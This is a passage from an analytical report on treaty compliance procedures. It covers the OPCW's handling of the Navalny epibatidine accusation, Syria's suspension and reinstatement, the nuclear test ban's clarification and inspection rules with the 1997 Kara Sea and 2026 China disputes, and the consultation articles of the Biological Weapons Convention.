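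The treaty's text does not support this second argument. Epibatidine is not on any of its lists, but those lists only determine which chemicals members must declare and open to routine inspection. Article II covers any chemical that can kill or harm people through its effect on life processes, whatever its origin, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as medicine or research. Killing a prisoner is not a permitted purpose. Toxins also fall under the Biological Weapons Convention, which Russia itself invoked against the United States in 2022.

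According to a second *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2026) from the OPCW, the five governments made a formal request on 5 March under paragraph 4 of Article IX, and France sent it to the council's chair. Under that paragraph the council obtains the answer, and it was due to meet five days later, so Russia's answer would concern all 41 of its members.

Germany's deputy representative, Korczynski (2026), explained the purpose on 11 March. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, he argued that the poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme alongside Novichok, and he hoped the council would help clarify the matter. Ukraine supported the effort, as did the Czech Republic (2026), which called on the secretariat to act. In the more carefully worded *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) told the council that the EU had "taken note with concern"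 of the five governments' conclusion.

Russia replied on 13 March, the last day of the session. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) and its *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) give the dates of the exchange, which can be set against the treaty's limits:

| Step | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The director-general forwards the request | 24 hours | His office's note has the same date as the request, 5 March |
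| Russia replies | 10 days | Russia replied on 13 March, after eight days |
| The council passes on the reply | 24 hours | The chair's note has the date 13 March but a distribution stamp of 19 March |
| The asking states may seek a special conference | After 60 days | France wrote to the council again on 4 May, the sixtieth day |

Russia replied two days before its deadline. The organisation had its own deadline for passing the reply to the five governments. It met that deadline if they received the reply when the chair signed the note, but missed it if they received the reply only in the general distribution six days later. Either way, the first round took no more than about two weeks.

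The timing of France's second note was probably deliberate. But a special session of the conference needs the support of one third of the members, which is now 65 of 193 states. In 2021, 45 states signed the questions, and in November 2026, 34 signed the appeal over tear gas, so the five governments would have needed many states that had signed neither.

At the council's next session, in July, Tarabrin rejected the charge that Russia refused to cooperate. RIA Novosti's *Envoy to the OPCW Denies Claims That Russia Is Unwilling to Cooperate* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia gives all its explanations on time and in the same style as its opponents' questions. He added that professional dialogue was practically impossible with delegations that wanted an admission of guilt and offered no facts.

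He was right about the timing of the March reply, and his complaint about the accusers has some basis. Korczynski had told the council "We know now" that Russia poisoned Navalny, and a few sentences later he asked for clarification. It is hard for a government to ask a neutral question when it has already announced its conclusion. Still, Russia could give an informative answer without admitting anything. Only Russia knows who had access to Navalny in the colony, what its own post-mortem examination showed, and whether any of its laboratories held epibatidine.

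The laboratory evidence in this case is weaker in one respect than in the earlier poisonings. In Salisbury and Berlin, OPCW experts took samples from the living victims. The accusation in February 2026 rested on the five governments' analyses of samples from Navalny, who had died two years earlier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington, urged the governments in a 2026 policy brief to request a technical assistance visit so that the OPCW could verify their claims. OPCW experts could repeat the chemical tests and use DNA to show that the tissue came from Navalny, but they would have to rely on other people's records of where the samples had been since his death.

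If the analyses are correct, an accident is very unlikely. The Czech delegation pointed out that epibatidine is not known to occur naturally in Russia and that its presence has no plausible innocent explanation. But chemists can make the toxin, and researchers use small amounts of it, so a positive test does not by itself show that a government was responsible. The case for government responsibility depends on where Navalny was. Korczynski argued that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity because Navalny died in a remote Russian prison. According to Korczynski, the Russian mission blamed Western secret services, but they would have had to reach a closely guarded prisoner in the Arctic. The circumstances make Russian officials by far the most likely culprits, though they do not show who gave the order.

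The claim of a second weapons programme goes much further than the claim of murder. One murder takes a tiny quantity of poison, which the killers could have bought or made once. To show a programme, the five governments would need evidence of production, such as a laboratory, staff or orders for materials. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* notes that it was unclear whether they had any such intelligence.

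### The conference of November 2026

At the meeting of the full membership in The Hague from 23 to 27 November, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the executive council. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN's *Russia Fails to Join the OPCW Executive Council for the Fourth Time in a Row* (2026). This was an election result, not a penalty under the convention, and Russia keeps all its treaty rights. Losing the seat is still one of the few practical consequences the disputes have had for Russia.

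Tarabrin objected that a bloc of states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the council's seats (Telyashev, 2026, *More Than a Third of OPCW Council Seats Go to Countries With a Single Political Interest*). Tarabrin thinks this lets them change the convention's meaning to suit themselves. That share would let them block a decision of substance, but it is far short of the votes needed to pass one.

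The next day his deputy, Azar Dzhioev, told the conference that Russia's accusers spoke as if they had already confirmed everything, but had offered no proof, or even a halfway plausible explanation, for any of the episodes. Life.ru's *Russia Accuses Several Countries of Falsifying Facts at the OPCW* (2026) reports both his speech and the director-general's announcement that the organisation's laboratories had confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the front line. Dzhioev's statement is too sweeping for the tear gas case, because the OPCW had been publishing test results for two years, though it did not name Russia in any of them.

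Neither the July council nor the November conference is known to have taken a decision on the epibatidine request. The organisation that would have to carry out any further investigation was also short of money. Unpaid contributions had reached 20 million euros, almost a quarter of the annual budget, and the director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, planned to suspend some operations from 1 December.

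The five governments could still demand a challenge inspection, which requires neither a satisfactory answer from Russia nor 65 supporters, but they would have to name the place to be inspected. If they named the penal colony, inspectors would arrive more than two years after Navalny's death. To search for the source of the toxin, the governments would need the address of a laboratory.

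## Syria and the route to a penalty

None of the disputes with Russia has led to a penalty under the convention. The OPCW has suspended a member's rights only once, in the case of Syria in April 2021. The suspension came about seven years after the first doubts, by a route that bypassed Article IX.

### The gaps in Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention on 14 September 2013, during a civil war and under Western pressure over poison gas attacks on the opposition. Under the convention, the OPCW's executive council decides how states that join so late must destroy their weapons. The council set the terms for Syria on 27 September and gave it seven days to supply further information about its arsenal. The UN Security Council backed the plan the same day in resolution 2118.

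Syria declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The chemicals it declared left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad, and inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But these checks could not establish whether the declaration was complete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report by the director-general, lists 26 issues that the technical secretariat has raised about the declaration since 2014. The secretariat had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared, or whose fate inspectors could not verify.

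### Three questions and four teams

The secretariat's Declaration Assessment Team began raising these gaps with Syrian officials in 2014. A separate Fact-Finding Mission determined whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons in reported attacks, but its mandate did not include identifying who had used them.

In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It found the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also attributed some attacks to the Islamic State. Its mandate ran out in November 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension.

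Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, recalled in his *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that several important cases remained. In the spring of 2018, 65 states, a third of the membership, asked for a special session of the conference. In June the conference told the secretariat to identify the perpetrators in Syrian cases on which the joint body had not reported. Arias created the Investigation and Identification Team to do this.

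The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian military jets had twice dropped sarin bombs and that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of the hospital. The attacks affected at least 106 people. The team reached these findings although Syria refused to cooperate or give it access. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

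### The council sets a deadline

Under Article IX, the process starts when one state questions another. In Syria's case the doubts came mainly from the secretariat, which must tell the council about any uncertainty it cannot resolve with the state concerned. Paragraph 36 of Article VIII then allowed the council to ask Syria to correct the problem by a set date. No government had to make a formal accusation, reveal its intelligence or demand a challenge inspection. The disadvantage is that the state faces no deadline until the council sets one, and the council had kept Syria on the agenda of every regular session since 2016 without doing so.

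It set one on 9 July 2020. Within 90 days Syria had to do three things:

- declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin and any chlorine intended for prohibited uses, along with the related facilities
- resolve every outstanding issue about its original declaration

Syria could hardly meet the first demand without admitting to attacks it denied, so the demand served more as a formal step towards a penalty than as a realistic request, at least while the same government was in power.

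The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) records 29 votes in favor of the request and three against, from China, Iran and Russia. Nine members abstained, among them India, Pakistan and South Africa. The request needed 28 votes, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against it, and it passed with one vote to spare.

On 20 July Arias wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister, setting out what Syria had to do and offering help. He had received no reply by 14 October, when he told the council that Syria had completed none of the three measures, according to the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2* (2020). The council had already decided to recommend action by the conference if Syria did not complete the measures.

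### The conference suspends Syria's rights

On 21 April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Syria, Russia, China and Iran were among those against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The abstentions did not count against the proposal, because the conference counts only votes for and against, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. The proposal therefore had 85 percent of the vote. If abstentions had counted, 87 votes out of 136 would have been 64 percent, just short of the required two thirds. The 87 states were also fewer than half of the convention's 193 members.

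The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), took away Syria's rights to vote in the conference and the council, to stand for election to the council, and to hold office in any of the organisation's bodies. The conference did not restrict Syria's right to request challenge inspections or its trade in chemicals, both of which Dorn and Scott had listed as possible losses. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its duties. It had no seat on the council in 2020, so its main immediate loss was one of the 193 votes in the conference.

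The decision mattered more for its conclusions about Syria's conduct. The conference condemned the Ltamenah attacks as the investigators had described them. It then reasoned that because Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed them all in 2013 and 2014. This amounts to a finding of non-compliance, although the investigators had claimed only reasonable grounds for their conclusion.

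The delay before the penalty depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Time until the suspension |
|---|---|
| The secretariat begins work on the gaps in the declaration, 2014 | About seven years |
| First of the three Ltamenah attacks, 24 March 2017 | Just over four years |
| The investigators' report, 8 April 2020 | Just over a year |
| The council's request, 9 July 2020 | About nine and a half months |
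| The 90 days run out, 7 October 2020 | About six and a half months |

Establishing who was responsible, and finding a body that could do so, took most of the time. The final stage might have been even shorter, but the conference met for only two days in late 2020 and did not resume its session until the following April.

The suspension did not change the Syrian government's behaviour. In November 2023 the conference decided that Syria still possessed and used chemical weapons, and it adopted collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to the country (OPCW, 2023). Forty-eight countries had proposed the decision.

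### The argument over identifying perpetrators

Russia and its supporters rejected the investigation behind the penalty. At the council's July 2020 session, Russia presented a joint statement on the Ltamenah report on behalf of 19 states, including itself, China, Iran and Syria. Russia's basic objection, which it repeated over Ukraine, is that the convention does not authorise the organisation to identify those responsible. The Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran (2021) called the team's mandate illegal and the case against Syria a "premeditated scenario".

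Pakistan had not supported the 2018 decision either, and it voted against the suspension. In the Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Pakistan (2021), it also complained about the "tyranny of numbers", since the conference had again decided by vote. The convention allows such votes, but Pakistan had identified a real risk, because members who think a majority has stretched the treaty may cooperate less with whatever it sets up.

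In his 2025 statement, Arias defended the mandate on the principle that those who use chemical weapons must be held accountable, which he considered part of customary international law. He pointed to its affirmation in a long series of UN resolutions and national statements, and in a declaration that the convention's members adopted unanimously at Ieper, Belgium, in 2015. This is a good argument for naming the culprits, but it doesn't settle whether the OPCW should name them.

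A better answer is in the convention itself, which requires the conference to take the necessary measures to ensure compliance. In Syria, the conference could not do this without knowing who was responsible for the attacks. Both the government and the Islamic State had used chemical weapons, so proof of an attack did not establish whether Syria had kept its obligations. The convention's rules for investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons. Identifying the air force that dropped them goes further, and states that read the organisation's powers narrowly can still object.

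Arias also conceded that a general power to identify perpetrators in any country had been "out of the question" in 2018. The conference endorsed the idea in principle but gave the secretariat the task only for Syria. Elsewhere, members would have to decide case by case, or the secretariat could support a state's own investigation, as it later did in Ukraine.

### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. A change of government does not release a state from its treaties, so the new authorities inherited the duty to declare everything, along with whatever Assad had hidden. They were willing to cooperate. Arias travelled to Damascus in February 2025, and his inspectors had visited nine sites by July, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025). In June 2025 the secretariat combined its work on Syria in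 a single Office of Special Missions.

Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW secretariat had information on more than 100 others with possible links to chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. Buried, decaying barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. The new authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to the OPCW's April monthly report. In March the inspectors had to leave Syria because of the security situation in the region, but they returned within weeks. In May they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets.

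These discoveries confirm that Assad's declaration was incomplete, as the secretariat had maintained for years. They came late, however, and do not alone prove who carried out the Ltamenah attacks. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that the Syrians had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Arias had warned that Syria could not guard all the suspected sites, and that some might hold leaking weapons too dangerous to move. In October 2025 the council therefore allowed faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases, using methods that still preserve evidence for investigators and prosecutors (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025).

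The new government could not easily get Syria's rights back. The 2021 decision allowed this only once the director-general reported that Syria had completed all three measures from 2020, and the new government first had to find out what Assad's officials had refused to disclose. On 28 November 2025 the conference changed the rule. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and said that this set no precedent.

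Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026 to include facilities, munitions and storage sites that Assad had left out. On 9 July the council restored all three rights. Qatar drafted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the council adopted it by consensus. The suspension had lacked that consensus, since Russia, China and Iran voted against it.

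Syria had still not met the original condition. Ten days before the decision, 19 of the 26 issues remained open, as Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, written for the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Abdulghany stresses that the decision neither accepts the declaration as complete nor affects the criminal responsibility of those who ordered the attacks. On the day of the decision, the council also approved arrangements for verifying storage and destruction at two Syrian sites.

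Restoring the rights early gave up some leverage, but it was reasonable, since keeping them suspended would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrecy. The change of government clearly did far more than the suspension to bring about Syria's cooperation. It is hard to judge how much the suspension contributed, because the new leaders had other reasons to cooperate, including wanting better relations with the West.

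In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). Inspectors have yet to visit most of the suspected sites. Abdulghany cites the director-general's estimate that the work will need about 12.3 million euros in extra funding in 2027, when the OPCW is already short of money.

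## The nuclear test ban: 48-hour answers in a treaty not yet in force

In Syria, inspectors found undeclared bombs and documents more than ten years after the government should have declared them. But some evidence of an underground nuclear test, such as radioactive gases that seep to the surface, can disappear within weeks. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, but they set many of the time limits in hours.

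The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, exists only as a preparatory commission with a provisional technical secretariat, but it already runs most of a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Governments that suspect a secret test can therefore refer to the same measurements, but they cannot use the treaty's procedures to settle a dispute.

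### Three ways to ask

Article IV sets out the treaty's verification system. Its section C gives a worried state three formal routes:

- It can ask the other state directly. The answer is due within 48 hours, and neither side has to tell anyone else about the exchange.
- It can ask the director-general for help. The director-general must supply any relevant information that the secretariat holds, and informs the executive council only if the asking state wishes.
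- It can have the executive council get an answer. The council has 24 hours to forward the question, the suspected state has 48 hours to reply, and the council has another 24 hours to pass the reply back. The council must inform all members of the question and the reply.

Getting an answer through the council takes at most four days, compared with 12 under the chemical convention. A state that finds the answer inadequate has much the same next steps as under that convention: a second question with no fixed deadline, then a council meeting.

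A request to the director-general can show whether a suspicion is worth pursuing, without anyone questioning the suspected state. Chalmers and Wingo suggest the staff could explain how they processed the data, how well the monitoring network was performing and what national stations outside that network had recorded.

Two days is enough for a government to deny a test or send the records of a mine blast, but hardly enough to investigate an accident at a weapons laboratory. Suspicions are also hard to raise quietly under the test ban. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their plants and past weapons, so Britain could ask about small inconsistencies in those declarations, but the test ban requires no routine declarations, and a question under it will usually amount to asking whether a government has set off a nuclear explosion.

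Chalmers and Wingo think states could still use section C for lesser matters, such as preparations at a test site or what counts as a nuclear explosion. The treaty does not define the term, but the nuclear-armed signatories seem to agree that it covers any test explosion with a nuclear yield. The United States takes this to mean any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, but it is unclear whether every other state does.

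### Thirty votes for an inspection

On-site inspectors have to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and, as far as possible, gather facts that might identify who caused it. Any state party can request an inspection on another's territory or in places no state controls, such as the high seas. It can base the request on data from the monitoring network, its own national technical means or both. Some negotiators wanted to exclude national technical means because a few states have much better ones than the rest. The United States insisted on keeping them, according to the article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website.

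At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for the inspection. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its own council vote to stop it. The Federation of American Scientists analysis describes a long dispute over which kind of rule to use. Some governments wanted a "red-light" system, in which inspections would start automatically unless the council objected. Others wanted a "green-light" system, in which the council would have to approve each one, in some cases by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. The final figure of 30 lies between that and a simple majority of 26.

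The rule matters most when governments would rather not take sides, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The two states involved may speak but not vote. If both sit on the council, 20 of the other 49 members can prevent an inspection by abstaining. Chalmers and Wingo cite a warning from the US National Academy of Sciences that the council might demand so much evidence that it never orders an inspection.

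The treaty sets these latest times, counted from the request:

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The director-general acknowledges the request |
| 6 hours | The director-general passes it to the suspected state |
| 24 hours | All members receive it |
| 96 hours | The council votes |
| 6 days | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 9 days | The inspectors start work in the inspection area |

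The director-general must also ask the suspected state for an explanation at once, even if the requesting state has already done so. The suspected state must reply within 72 hours, which leaves the council roughly a day to consider the reply. If the state replies late, the council may already have approved the inspection.

The team can have up to 40 members, or more during drilling, and none may be citizens of the requesting or inspected state. The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres but may not stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction. Within it, the inspected state can restrict access to sensitive sites of up to four square kilometres each, with a combined area of up to 50 square kilometres.

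The team reports on its progress within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless 26 council members vote to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs 26 votes in favor, and so does any extension beyond the normal 60 days. With the longest extension, an inspection could take 130 days.

As under the chemical convention, the council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty or abused the right to request an inspection. Article V allows the strongest measures, from suspending a state's rights to referring the case to the United Nations.

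Most council decisions of substance need 34 votes, four more than an inspection needs. A state could therefore win enough support to send inspectors but not enough for the council to act on what they found. It could instead seek a special session of the conference, where all members sit, but that needs the backing of a majority of all members, compared with a third under the chemical convention.

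### Whether a state must ask first

Negotiators disagreed for three years over whether a state should have to seek clarification before it could get an inspection. Israel, India and Pakistan were among those that wanted this requirement, according to Chalmers and Wingo. Some governments also wanted technical experts to assess the suspected state's answer before the council considered the inspection request. Opponents feared that the short-lived traces of an explosion would vanish in the meantime. Some proposed asking the questions while the council deliberated, and others wanted to drop the separate section on clarification.

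Both sides had a good case. An innocent government would much rather explain a mine blast than receive 40 inspectors, and the council decides better after hearing the explanation. But every extra day of talks helps a guilty government.

The final text is a compromise. States should first seek clarification "whenever possible", but they can request an inspection without doing so. The director-general questions the suspected state while the council deliberates. Under the treaty's protocol, a state requesting an inspection must give the council, whose approval it needs, the results of any attempt at clarification or explain why there was none.

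The compromise leaves room for argument about when clarification is possible and how much effort is enough. In 2002 a working group of the preparatory commission began drafting guidelines, forms and template letters for the procedure. A year later it shelved the work indefinitely, and nobody has resumed it. Chalmers and Wingo report no reason for the decision. The old disagreement may have contributed, and there was little urgency while the treaty was not in force.

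Chalmers and Wingo would prefer the signatories to discuss what they expect from clarification, rather than simply finish the drafts. Rules on what states may ask and submit could discourage bad-faith questions, which carry no penalty under the test ban, unlike abusive requests for inspections. But detailed rules could also obstruct a state with good reason to suspect an explosion. The discussions would have to include states outside the treaty, because it cannot take effect without Israel, India and Pakistan.

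### What the preparatory commission can do

The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. All 44 took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. By February 2026, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, but the 178 did not include nine of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Until the treaty takes effect, there is no executive council to receive a complaint, and no state has a duty under the treaty to answer within 48 hours or admit inspectors.

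The preparatory commission can meanwhile build and run the monitoring network. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified and operating. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases. The host countries own and operate the stations, but the measurements go to a data centre in Vienna, which distributes them in raw and processed form.

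This gives governments a common body of evidence that the chemical convention lacks. Each government still has to judge the data for itself, and some have additional sensors and far more experts.

The commission also rehearses inspections. According to Chalmers and Wingo (2024), it had held two large field exercises and scheduled a third for 2025. They consider it highly likely that an inspection would now detect evidence of an explosion equivalent to more than about 100 tons of conventional explosive. The exercises test the equipment and the inspectors, but not whether 30 governments would vote for an inspection.

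Countries can also invite the commission's staff to their test sites. Its executive secretary visited Russia's Novaya Zemlya site in 2003 and the American site in Nevada in 2023. Such visits can clear up misunderstandings about construction or drilling seen in satellite images. They provide weaker evidence than an inspection because the host decides what to show.

### The Kara Sea tremor of 1997

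On 16 August 1997, less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. A prototype of the data centre, then in Arlington, Virginia, calculated a location within about an hour. But the most important station for the region, in northern Norway, was under repair. According to *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), a report from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, the centre's initial analysis indicated that the event might have happened on land and resembled an explosion.

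American intelligence also believed that Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at the test site in the middle of that month. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts at first told senior officials the tremor came from a nuclear explosion. At the end of August, American spokesmen described an event with "explosive characteristics".

The United States, Norway and Finland asked Russia for an explanation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIAN NUCLEAR TEST ON NOVAYA ZEMLYA*. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said the event was "an ordinary earthquake" in the Kara Sea, the Arms Control Association reported.

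Outside scientists could check that answer. Norwegian seismologists and colleagues at a Russian centre on the Kola Peninsula analysed the data separately and added readings from Finnish stations outside the treaty's network. They placed the tremor in the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site. They also found a smaller tremor that had occurred in the same area about four hours after the first.

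Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, concluded in the journal *Nature* that the tremor had to be an earthquake. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, so a nuclear test would have needed a vast drilling operation, and there was no sign of one. They also compared P waves, which compress the rock, with S waves, which shear it. Explosions produce relatively strong P waves, but a station in northern Finland had recorded the weaker ones typical of an earthquake. The P and S waves also arrived about eight seconds further apart than those from a Soviet nuclear test in 1990, so the tremor had started farther from the station than the test site was.

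NORSAR was more cautious, and considered the comparison of the waves inconclusive and the data too limited to prove that the event was an earthquake. But the scientists agreed on the location, and that was enough to undermine the accusation.

The US government took longer to give it up. In late September some officials still called the event unresolved. The director of the prototype data centre was due to present the data at a research conference that month, but officials withdrew their permission. In October the newspaper report *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* described two explanations for the delay: lingering distrust of Russian activity near the test site, and reluctance by the CIA and senior policymakers to admit a mistake.

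On 4 November the CIA (1997) announced that the tremor was "almost certainly" neither nuclear nor connected with the work at the test site. It still could not say with certainty whether an earthquake or an explosion caused it. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) points out that ruling out a nuclear test took more than two months, even though the location strongly suggested an earthquake.

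The shared data helped outsiders defend Russia against a false accusation but could not make the accuser withdraw it. The treaty's deadlines might not have helped. If the United States had demanded an inspection immediately, the council would have had to vote within 96 hours, but some of the useful recordings reached the scientists only weeks later. Richards and Kim warned that governments may need to decide quickly, before the best data arrive. The negotiators chose speed to save short-lived evidence, which increases the risk of sending inspectors to the site of an earthquake.

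### The American accusation against China in 2026

The second dispute concerns a much smaller event. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed body in Geneva. Fortune (2026) reported that he accused China of having secretly set off nuclear explosions and of preparing tests with intended yields of hundreds of tons. The United States had the speech circulated as an official Conference document, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

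DiNanno dated one "yield-producing test" to 22 June 2020 and said China used decoupling to hide its activities, according to ThePrint. Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. Richards and Kim had estimated that at Novaya Zemlya, a magnitude 3 tremor would correspond to about 50 tonnes of explosive in close contact with the rock, but to a few thousand tonnes in a big enough cavity. Analysts therefore cannot infer the size of a test from the strength of the tremor unless they know how the testers prepared the site.

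The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the network had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear weapon test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. He added that the network could detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima explosion. His claim is more modest than an American estimate, cited by Chalmers and Wingo, that a state would have to stay below 100 tons to be 90 percent sure of evading the seismic stations.

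China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, at first rejected "false narratives" about a Chinese nuclear threat without directly addressing the alleged test. Li Song, the Chinese ambassador in Vienna, gave a fuller reply on 11 February. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), he cited Floyd's statement as full proof that the accusation was groundless. He accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, and urged it to renew the five recognised nuclear powers' commitment to a testing moratorium.

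On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The signal came from PS23, a station in Kazakhstan that is part of the CTBTO's network. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw would not give the size of the explosion.

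In a second statement from Floyd that day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The positions it gave for them are almost 60 kilometres apart. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

His two statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread. The network had found nothing that looked like a nuclear test, which is not the same as finding nothing, and it could not be expected to identify a test as small as the one alleged. Li's conclusion therefore went beyond the evidence.

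The second statement does not confirm the American account either. The United States described a single test, while the network detected two events. The alleged decoupling also makes the accusation hard to refute with seismic data, because a successfully muffled explosion would leave only a weak signal. The War Zone notes that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report mentioned no such test in China. By 17 February 2026 no other government had confirmed the allegation, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) from PISM, a Polish research institute. The public evidence does not establish whether China conducted the test, though the United States may have better intelligence than it has published.

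In Geneva on 23 February, Yeaw presented what he called newly declassified details, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Shen, who had not directly addressed the alleged test on 6 February, now called the accusation "completely unfounded", Newsday reported.

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and expected a reply within two days. It could also have requested an inspection, using both the PS23 recording and its own intelligence. But it would have had to submit all the data behind the request and win 30 votes based on a very faint signal. It would also have had to choose where to look, because the two positions the CTBTO later published are too far apart to fit in one inspection area. By 2026, the short-lived radioactive gases would have been gone for years.

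Both governments would have to ratify the treaty before they could settle such a dispute under its rules. China says it firmly supports the treaty but has not ratified it. The Trump administration opposes the treaty, and in October 2025 the president threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The United States also accuses Russia of small supercritical tests. A senior Russian diplomat said in 2023 that his country would resume testing only if the United States did so first. An American test in response to suspected Chinese or Russian ones could therefore lead Russia to resume testing too, even if the suspicions were wrong.

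## Consultation without inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention is in force, and has been since 1975. But it has no monitoring stations, inspectors or executive council, so its members have much less to help them assess a suspected violation. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons but allows work with the same materials for peaceful purposes such as medicine. An accusation may therefore depend on the purpose of a laboratory's work, which is hard to judge from outside.

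### Articles V and VI

Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems with the treaty, either directly or through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. It sets no deadlines. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) traces some of the wording to the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. That treaty also let members verify each other's compliance, but the negotiators of the biological convention left this out. The legal expert Jozef Goldblat objected in 1972 that friendly countries do not need a consultation clause and that it does not work between countries at war.

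Under Article VI, a member that "finds" another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council and should submit "all possible evidence". Members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Council does not have to start one. The negotiators considered a companion resolution in which the Council would declare its readiness to act, without a veto, but dropped it. The article also puts the steps in an awkward order, because a state normally needs an investigation before it can find a breach.

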